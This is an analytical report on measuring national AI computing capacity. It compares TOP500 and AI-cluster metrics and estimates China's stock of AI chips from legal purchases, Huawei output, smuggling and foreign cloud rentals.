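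The few Chinese machines on the list are therefore not a fair sample. Tom's Hardware suggests that LineShine was safer to disclose than other machines because its design is entirely domestic, so Washington has no Western parts to cut off. An analyst at the research firm Intersect360 told Reuters that he was surprised by China's decision to submit the result, not by the machine's speed.

insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China had several exascale-class systems outside the list, and one of them appears in a scientific paper. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes training AI models of the forces between atoms on two machines, LineShine and the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS). CNIS has 5,632 nodes, each with eight accelerators capable of 470 teraflop/s at 16 bits. Its 16-bit peak is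 therefore about 21 exaflop/s, equal to 21,000 H100s and nearly twice LineShine's. If these specifications are right, China's top-ranked supercomputer is not even its best scientific supercomputer for AI.

Some American centres also choose not to take part in the TOP500, including the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, according to The Next Platform. But the largest omission is commercial data centres. In November 2026 the three largest AI data centres by power capacity were in New Carlisle, Memphis and Abilene, all in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). None of them appears in the TOP500's top ten. China's commercial sites are missing as well. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, four times LineShine's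 8-bit figure.

Even if these companies ran Linpack, the ranking would not reflect their AI capacity. Dongarra and Luszczek note that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are slower at 64-bit arithmetic than the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. A company that replaces its H100s with Blackwell chips can therefore gain AI speed and lose Linpack speed. Eagle, Microsoft's H100 cluster, has a quarter of LineShine's Linpack speed, but the core count in its TOP500 entry implies about 14,400 H100s, which gives it a higher 16-bit peak than LineShine.

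The two kinds of machine are also getting faster at different rates. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and early 2025. For the fastest TOP500 machine, they cite a factor of about 1.45 a year over the three decades to 2023. By March 2025, El Capitan had 22% of the 16-bit speed of the largest company-owned system.

### What the H100-equivalent leaves out

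The H100-equivalent compares chips by their peak 8-bit speed. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* specifies "dense" operations, which excludes the higher speeds that vendors advertise for calculations that skip zeros. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch uses its 16-bit speed.

The result is based only on arithmetic speed and ignores memory. A chip running a language model has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it produces text, and it often sits idle until they arrive. LineShine's processors each have 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the chip, and read it at about 4 terabytes per second. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and reads it at about 3.35 terabytes per second. With some 45,000 processors, LineShine matches about 54,000 H100s in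 memory speed but only 18,000 in memory size. Neither figure is sufficient alone, so a planner concerned with inference needs both.

The total also leaves out networking. A thousand chips in each of twenty cities add up to the same total as 20,000 chips in one hall, but the single hall is much better for a large training run because the chips constantly exchange results. For this reason, Pilz and colleagues count only systems on one continuous campus. Even then, they caution that a system's theoretical speed does not guarantee that it is useful for large-scale training.

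The third omission is software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. LineShine's peak is also hard to reach. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer* reports an AI training speed of 1.54 exaflop/s, a fifth of the machine's HPL-MxP result, even though the developers had tailored their programs closely to the processor. If that run used mostly 16-bit numbers, it reached about 14% of the machine's peak. Pilz and colleagues assume 40% for large training runs in general, and at that rate about 4,000 H100s would match LineShine's training speed.

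Epoch AI acknowledges that the H100-equivalent does not perfectly reflect real performance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses it and warns against relying on operations per second alone. The unit is good enough to distinguish a country with a million chips from one with ten thousand, but not to settle a claim that depends on a factor-of-two difference.

### Why China's share is 15%, 10% or 5%

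Three published figures for China's share of the world's AI computing differ by a factor of three. They count different things.

| What the estimators counted | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers, by location | March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
| AI chips, by the country where they ended up | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| AI chips, by recorded owner | end of 2025 | over 70% for five hyperscalers alone | just over 5% for all Chinese companies |

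The 15% comes from Pilz and colleagues, who compared machines by 16-bit speed. By that measure, the American machines in their dataset were together 4.8 times as fast as the Chinese ones. The paper also gives the totals in H100-equivalents, 850,000 for the United States and 110,000 for China, a ratio of 7.7. The machines are the same, but chips without an 8-bit mode count for less in H100-equivalents, and China apparently had more of them. This ratio is close to the 7.2 implied by the shares by chip destination. Much of the difference between 15% and 10% may therefore come from the choice of precision rather than any change in China's position.

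The 10% figure comes from customs records and estimates of domestic production, and it includes the chips that China makes itself. The figure of just over 5% comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which relies mainly on company accounts and analysts' estimates. It includes Huawei's chips but leaves out smuggled ones. Epoch separately estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000. China's recorded holdings were about 1 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Adding the median smuggling estimate raises China's share to about 8%, and the low and high estimates raise it to 7% and 13%. Smuggling can thus explain most of the gap between 5% and 10%, though the two figures also cover different periods.

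The American figures of 72% and "over 70%" measure different things, so their agreement is partly a coincidence. The 72% covers all chips located in the United States, regardless of owner, while the other figure covers chips owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, including those in their many data centres abroad. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's capacity. The five companies' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

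None of these figures measures who uses the computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they train on, so a list of owners would suggest that two of the leading AI developers have almost no computing power. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceX, but Anthropic uses it too. The 5% figure likewise excludes any chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, so even if it is accurate, it doesn't show the limit of what those companies can use.

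### How much of the world the datasets cover

The national shares rest on incomplete data. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage varies between owners, from about half of Meta's capacity to none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues warn that adding a single system could shift the distribution noticeably. China's recorded share rose to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell, and they do not know whether the rise was real. But they consider the country shares for 2025 robust because they checked those shares against other sources. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who also used Epoch's cluster data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data are limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

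Epoch's survey of data centres is newer and relies heavily on satellite images. It covered 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of March 2026, about 26% of the 20.2 million that vendors had sold through 2025, according to Epoch AI. The researchers looked for the largest sites first, so the survey is good evidence of who has the biggest data centre but not of national totals. It also goes out of date quickly, because the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

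The ownership data cover far more chips but also have gaps. They include only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei, so they omit those from China's smaller chipmakers and LineShine's processors. Vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server maker, and the chips may not be running until months later. Epoch AI publishes medians with 90% ranges where it has a model that can produce them. For Google's own TPU chips, the median is almost 4 million H100-equivalents and the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million. That range reflects uncertainty about recorded chips and does not account for chips missing from the records.

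### Matching the measure to the question

An analyst checking a judgment about computing power can start with the measure it uses. A national ranking, chip count or power figure may be accurate but irrelevant to the conclusion. The table lists common questions, suitable measures and signs that a judgment relies on the wrong measure.

| Question | Suitable measure | Signs of the wrong measure |
|---|---|---|
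| Can the actor run very large physical simulations? | Linpack for 64-bit speed, with HPCG for work that depends on memory | The author cites AI chips or 8-bit speeds, or treats absence from the TOP500 as absence of a machine |
| How well does a scientific supercomputer handle AI arithmetic? | HPL-MxP, or peak speed at a stated precision | The author gives exaflops without a precision, or compares one machine's HPL-MxP score with another's Linpack score |
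| Can the actor train a large model at one site? | H100-equivalents at that site, checked at 16 bits and against its network and software | The author cites a TOP500 rank or a national total |
| Can the actor run a finished model for many users? | Memory size and speed as well as H100-equivalents | The author cites only operations per second |
| How much AI computing is inside a country? | Chips by location or final destination, including domestic and smuggled ones | The author uses recorded ownership, or counts TOP500 entries |
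| How much AI computing do a country's companies own? | Chips by owner, at home and abroad | The author assumes that every chip is in the owner's home country |
| How much AI computing can the actor use? | Chips it owns and can use, plus chips it rents | The author treats a share of ownership or location as a limit on use |

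## Counting the AI chips inside China

Analysts can estimate how much AI computing power is inside China by adding up the chips that Chinese companies buy legally from foreign makers, those that Chinese factories produce, and those that smugglers bring in. They convert the number of each type of chip into H100-equivalents. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, counts as 0.77 of an H100, so 650,000 of them add about 499,000 H100-equivalents.

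In April 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published a full count of this kind, covering chips up to about the end of 2025.

| How the chips got there | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |

Together these come to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, not including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk gives no range for this subtotal. Adding the three low ends and the three high ends gives 1.1 to 3.0 million, but that is too wide for a 90% range, because the total would reach either end only if all three estimates were far off in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a common shortcut is to square each estimate's distance from its limit on each side, add the squares and take the square root.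 The range then becomes roughly 1.4 to 2.7 million. Nearly all the uncertainty on the high side comes from the smuggling estimate.

### Legal purchases and the chips designed for China

Until October 2022, Chinese companies could buy the same AI chips as anyone else, including Nvidia's A100. The Bureau of Industry and Security then restricted chips based on how fast they do arithmetic and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had about the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100 but slower connections to other chips. Both stayed on sale for a year.

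In October 2023 the Bureau restricted both chips and set much stricter limits on arithmetic. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the contemporary H200 but very fast memory. AMD made a similar chip, the MI308X. Nvidia sold the H20 until April 2025, when the Bureau began to require a licence for its sale. The US government lifted that restriction in July 2025, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

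| Chip | Main sales period | Chips sold to China | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | after October 2023, to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| MI308X | same period as the H20 | 32,500 | 22,000 |

These figures come from ChinaTalk, which drew most of them from Epoch AI's data. They are the most reliable part of the count because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. The A100 figure is the least certain because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide, and analysts have to guess China's share. Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for the Chinese market, so their sales are easier to attribute to China.

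The H100-equivalent is also most misleading for the H20. According to *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 for inference because of its fast memory. At that rate, the 1.5 million H20s match about 1.8 million H100s for inference, which equals ChinaTalk's entire subtotal in H100-equivalents. Estimates of China's capacity to run models for many users should therefore count the H20s separately.

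### Licences for the H200

US policy loosened again in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory. In January 2026 the Bureau began reviewing licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming it would deny them. Exporters had to show that the sales would not reduce supply to American customers, that the buyers screened their own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips.

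In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of the licences. Companies had applied to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the Bureau had approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent could each get 150,000, half from Nvidia and half from AMD through subsidiaries. Alibaba could get 75,000 and Baidu 43,000. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that the tables are dated 11 May 2026 and mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped".

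Some chips arrived later. Nvidia described its shipments as limited, and it took in $2.4 billion in one quarter from sales of the H200 and related chips in China. H100s were valued at about $25,000 each in two of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, about a ninth of the approved number. This estimate is rough because H200s may cost more and AMD's deliveries are unknown.

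Further deliveries look unlikely for now. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the company would ship no more of these licensed chips to China and had left them out of its revenue forecast, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead told CNBC that sales had been limited because Beijing had not authorised imports. A policy change in Washington would therefore not restart the trade unless Beijing also allowed imports.

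If the suppliers had delivered all the approved chips, China would have gained about 880,000 H100-equivalents. That would have nearly tripled the legal purchases and raised the in-country subtotal from 1.8 million to 2.7 million, an increase of almost half. For a planner, this increase over the existing stock is the relevant measure. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market, which is a fair comparison for an investor in Nvidia.

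Filling the full request would have had an even larger effect. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another think tank, calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

The records also give some indication of who would use the chips. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. Being on the list doesn't prove that the Chinese armed forces can use a company's chips. Analysts also can't assume that the named buyers would be the users, because Nvidia's applications included two firms that the committee's chairman called suspected "smuggling fronts", although Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as low in every application.

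### Huawei's output and what limits it

Chinese production is the largest of the three parts, and Huawei accounts for most of it. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, which together provide 701,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents. Nine smaller makers, led by Alibaba's chip business, T-Head, supply the other 203,000 or so.

Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated speed. This is true of recorded sales but probably not of all the chips in the country. ChinaTalk's figures for legal Nvidia purchases add up to 441,000 H100-equivalents, and most smuggled chips are also Nvidia's. Including the smuggling estimate raises Nvidia's total to about 890,000.

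Huawei's first limit is the manufacturing process. It designs its chips but depends on other companies to make them, mainly SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. US export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. As a result, its best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this two-to-one advantage until at least 2030.

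A less mature process also produces more defects, and a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain one. This is probably why Huawei made its newest chip, the Ascend 950, smaller than the 910C. The 950 has only half the 8-bit speed of an H100, so it counts for less than the older 910C. Many 910Cs contained silicon from TSMC. Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of it in 2024 through another company, in breach of US controls.

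High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit now. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of it in late 2024, just before US controls on its sale took effect, and Huawei has been using up that stockpile. China's main memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce its own. Based on the memory available for each chip type, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. The last column below converts the chips to H100-equivalents, counting each 950 as 0.5 and each 910C as 0.77.

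| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese firms can make | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and earlier smuggling | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 40,000 |

The rounded figures add up to 870,000, close to Epoch AI's total of 880,000. Over 40% of the production counted as Chinese depends on foreign memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026, after which Huawei will need to obtain more Chinese memory, rely on more smuggling, or make more chips with slower memory.

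Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of Epoch AI's ranges most favourable to Huawei. The total of 1.5 million Huawei chips matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's expectations, but the breakdown by chip model is less certain. Epoch AI inferred the quantity of smuggled memory from unusual revenue at two distributors and calls that estimate highly speculative.

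CFR's analysts argue that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half as much as Nvidia. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates. If Nvidia makes 26 times as much as Huawei, a hundredfold increase would put Huawei well ahead of Nvidia's current output, and Nvidia would have to grow about eightfold for CFR's claim to hold.

There is good evidence that Huawei's output is growing quickly. It made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, so the 2026 figure would be nearly double. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to put 30,000 wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) into production each month for high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025, and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

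This may not close the gap, according to Epoch AI's model. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and would pair each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power, giving its chips nearly 200 times the total computing power of Huawei's. By 2028, Nvidia's lead in memory would shrink to 11 times, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte would grow to 9 times, leaving a total gap of about 100 times. Huawei would then be making around 1 million H100-equivalents a year. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, it would make 12 to 18 million in 2030, at most 18% of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

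These ratios matter when judging whether China can match the United States, but much less when judging whether it can reach a fixed amount of computing power. In the invented example of Country A, the limit was 20,000 H100-equivalents, about 2% of Huawei's output for 2026. A government with priority access to Huawei's chips could get enough for a cluster of that size from little more than a week of production.

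### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Smugglers do not report their sales, but they leave evidence both outside and inside China. Prosecutors and journalists outside China identify chips that have gone missing from legitimate supply chains. Inside China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal, journalists can talk to the dealers. Epoch AI estimated the total separately from each kind of evidence.

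The diversion estimate draws on a list of publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nine-tenths of the total. In one, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia later recorded at the company's sites. The missing chips may not be in China, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

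The researchers then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, and divided the result by the share of smuggling they thought investigators had detected. Since nobody knows these values, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer calculates the total many times, each time picking a random value for each unknown from its plausible range. From the diversion cases, Epoch AI got a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with the middle 90% of results between 180,000 and 1.6 million.

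The detection rate matters most. Epoch AI's median is about 25%, based partly on estimates that investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Its text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, though a footnote puts the upper end at 60%. The table below shows the effect of different rates. The middle column assumes every allegation is true. The right-hand column starts from 133,000 H100-equivalents, the reduced amount implied by a median of 530,000 and a detection rate of 25%.

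| Detection rate | Total smuggled if all 282,000 count | Total smuggled if 133,000 count |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 530,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 170,000 |

With the lower starting figure, reducing the detection rate from 80% to 10% raises China's total stock from about 1.5 million to 2.7 million. None of the evidence for the rate comes from chip smuggling. Using a single rate is also crude because two cases dominate the list. Investigators may well find most of the billion-dollar schemes and few of the small ones, and dividing the big cases by 25% would then make the total too high.

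The resale estimate starts from the number of dealers, so it doesn't need a detection rate. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI assumed that 38 to 150 dealers each sold 204 to 12,000 chips that year. Because these ranges are so wide, their middle values are taken as geometric means, about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips each, which gives 117,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, which raises the total to about 143,000.

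This is very close to the estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The agreement is expected, because Epoch AI took most of these assumptions from CNAS. Epoch AI's full simulation, which also covers 2025 and allows for a few very large dealers, gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

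Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to diversion, and got 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than either original range, which is justified only if the two estimates tend to err in different directions. But they share some evidence. Several cases appear in both lists, and some of the servers that reporters saw on sale in China may be the same ones that prosecutors say Supermicro employees diverted. A cautious planner could instead use a range of 180,000 to 2.3 million.

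ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 also builds on the CNAS paper, so it is not independent confirmation. It is also sensitive to news. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro allegations became public.

### The gap in the trade records

Customs data offer a check that doesn't depend on dealers or detection rates. When one country ships goods to another, both normally record the trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion difference consistent with large-scale smuggling. Smuggling could produce this gap because smugglers have a much stronger reason to hide shipments from Malaysian officials than from Chinese ones.

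Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case imply a price of about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy around 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of the 660,000. The gap supports the view that smuggling is large, but it covers only one route and can't confirm the total. Two countries' trade records often differ for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit, and some of the servers may not contain AI chips. Some of the chips may also belong to cases already on Epoch AI's list, so adding the 180,000 to the estimate could count them twice.

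This route may now become harder to use. According to EconoTimes, a new US rule on chip exports took effect on 19 November 2026. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. It is mainly meant to stop Chinese customers from renting computing power there, but it also lets officials examine sales to countries that smugglers have used.

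### Bringing the count up to date

ChinaTalk's figures are about a year old and can only be partly updated. The table below adds Huawei's estimated output for 2026 and the rough estimate of H200 deliveries. For smuggling, it shows the median estimates from both ChinaTalk and Epoch AI.

| How the chips got there | To the end of 2025 | Added in 2026 | To the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | about 100,000 | 560,000 |
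| Chinese production | 904,000 | 880,000 (Huawei only) | 1.8 million |
| Smuggling | 452,000 to 660,000 | no estimate | 452,000 to 660,000 |
| Total | 1.8 to 2.0 million | about 1.0 million | 2.8 to 3.0 million |

The 2026 total is more likely too low than too high, because it leaves out a year of smuggling and a year of production by the smaller Chinese makers. But some of Huawei's 2026 chips will not be running until 2027, and ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have worn out.

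In Epoch AI's database of chip imports, updated in November 2026, China's share is about 10%. Applying that share to the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 gives 2.0 million, at the top of the range for that year. The agreement is encouraging, but the estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI share much of their data on Nvidia and Huawei.

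Applying the same 10% to the end of 2026 would be risky. Nvidia alone is adding 23 million H100-equivalents this year, which would bring the world total to at least 43 million. A 10% share of that would be 4.3 million, and the updated count for China is well below this. Either China's share is falling or the count is missing more than a million H100-equivalents, and the published figures don't show which. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the doubling time for new computing capacity worldwide at nine months, so even a year-old share needs checking.

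A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflop/s at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit speed, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's subtotal, but at 8-bit speed it equals only 800,000. The figure is weak evidence for either total because its precision is not stated and it is unclear whether officials included smuggled chips.

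### Huawei's Horinger site from above

All these estimates are based on sales, production and allegations. Satellite images can show whether large numbers of chips are running at a site. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a useful test because it holds Chinese chips, which are hard to trace through foreign companies' accounts.

Epoch AI tracked the site building by building. Its analysts consider a building operational when it is complete and shows signs of activity, such as parked cars, water vapour above the cooling towers, or coloured streaks in the image from spinning fans. They estimate the electricity supply from the cooling equipment, then work out the number of chips from company statements, the chips available at the time and the power each chip needs.

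| Date | Buildings in operation | H100-equivalents | Power for computers, megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 41,000 | 87 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 81,000 | 170 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 4 | 104,000 | 216 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 5 | 141,000 | 351 |

The last row shows how such a projection works. The fifth building reportedly has room for 100,000 chips, and Epoch AI assumes that 76% of that space will be in use, the reported rate for the area. Each Ascend 950 counts as half an H100, so the building adds about 38,000 H100-equivalents. An error in the occupancy rate would change the estimate proportionally, and satellite images cannot show whether the racks are full.

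Horinger now has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 but uses 18% as much power, because Huawei's chips need about two and a half times as much electricity for the same rated speed. An analyst who assumed that Horinger's 170 megawatts powered American chips would estimate its capacity at about 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

The site confirms that Huawei can install its chips in large numbers and that its capacity there roughly quadrupled in fourteen months. It is much weaker evidence about the national total, because it holds only about 3% of the chips in the updated count.

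### Common errors in these counts

Someone checking another analyst's figure for China can look for these mistakes:

- Treating approvals as deliveries. Inquisitr paraphrased a former US official as saying that companies on the Pentagon's list had received over 30% of the AI chips sent to China. The records support that percentage only for approved chips.
- Counting the same chips twice. Horinger's chips are already part of Huawei's production. Adding Epoch AI's diversion and resale estimates would give 1.2 million smuggled H100-equivalents, because both describe the same trade.
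- Confusing chips with H100-equivalents. China's 1.5 million H20s are worth only 224,000. ChinaTalk made a smaller error of this kind when it treated CNAS's 140,000 smuggled chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents. Many were probably older A100s, and Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to 103,000. With that figure, ChinaTalk's smuggling total would be 415,000.
- Treating sales to Chinese customers as chips in China. Customers in China and Hong Kong supplied about 9.5% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter it reported in November 2026, but a Chinese company can install its chips in another country.
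- Assuming that Chinese production is independent of imports. A ban on foreign memory that worked perfectly would have removed over 40% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

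## Counting computing power rented from abroad

The count of chips inside China leaves out those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated this rented computing power at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, more than any of its estimates for legal purchases, Chinese production or smuggling. The rental estimate is the least certain of the four. In November 2026, the US government adopted a rule that could remove much of this rented computing power.

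### How a company uses a chip it may not import

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia uploads its programs and data over the internet. The provider's chips run the programs, and the company downloads the result. If the company is training a model, the result is a file containing the finished model's parameters. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, the computing power crosses the Chinese border even though the chip never does.

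For years US law treated renting out a chip's computing power differently from shipping the chip. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in January 2009 that export rules do not apply to supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014. An export meant that hardware or code left the country, or that a foreign user could download the code. A cloud customer who sends in work and gets back results receives neither the provider's hardware nor its code.

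In 2009, few cloud providers could rent out anything close to a leading supercomputer. Renting computing power from abroad began to matter much more in October 2022, when the first US controls on AI chips gave Chinese companies a reason to look for chips elsewhere. When the US government tightened those controls a year later, CNAS (2023) listed access to cloud computing among the difficult unresolved issues.

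Chinese companies found it harder to own chips abroad than to rent them. Exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. BIS confirmed this in June 2026, according to Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China (Federal Register, 2026). An exporter therefore had a better chance of getting a licence to send H200s to a Chinese company in Shanghai than to that company's own data centre in Malaysia. But if a Malaysian company owned the chips, the Chinese company could rent them without a licence.

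### Cloud accounts, specialist providers and dedicated data centres

The simplest way to rent computing power from abroad is through an account with a general cloud company. iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the US Entity List, rented access to Nvidia A100s through cloud providers and third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Outsiders can rarely see such use because it is mixed in with many other customers' work. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their computing serves companies based in China, and none would say.

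Other customers lease capacity from neoclouds, providers whose main business is renting out AI chips. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company in the smuggling allegations, built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot.

The largest customers can have a whole data centre built for them. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is reportedly the customer for a cluster that the American company Oracle runs in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk also cites Wall Street Journal reporting that ByteDance worked with Nvidia through another operator, Aolani Cloud.

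| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Reported customer or provider | Where an analyst can look |
|---|---|---|---|
| General cloud account | A large cloud company | iFlytek (customer) | The provider's customer records, which are seldom public |
| Capacity leased from a specialist | A company that mainly rents out AI chips | Megaspeed (provider) | Import records, company accounts and tender documents |
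| Data centre built for one customer | An operator from outside China | ByteDance (customer) | Satellite images, building permits and loan documents |

The categories overlap because a specialist provider may build a site for a single customer. An analyst who lists some sites by operator and others by customer can easily count the same chips twice.

### How ChinaTalk reached 1.03 million

ChinaTalk gave each known project or group of data centres a range of possible sizes and combined the ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation, as it did for smuggling. The median estimate was 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

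The inputs vary in quality:

- The ByteDance-Oracle cluster in Johor is the biggest variable.
- Tencent and Alibaba have projects across Southeast Asia, whose sizes ChinaTalk also entered as ranges.
- For a few sites, including one used by the Chinese company INF Tech, the number of chips is confirmed, so the range is narrower.
- For data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, the ranges come from tender documents and other reports.
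- A multiplier allows for rented computing that nobody has discovered.

Like the detection rate in the smuggling estimates, the multiplier is hard to estimate because there is little evidence of how much has gone undetected. If the known sites held 700,000 H100-equivalents (an invented figure), a multiplier of 1.2 would give a total of 840,000, and one of 2 would give 1.4 million.

The weakest guess is how much computing power the specialist providers rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk had heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking these providers for capacity, but did not know how many had agreed or how much they had supplied. It warns that this could greatly skew the estimate. These deals leave less evidence than a data centre built for ByteDance, and providers have good reason to keep quiet about their Chinese tenants.

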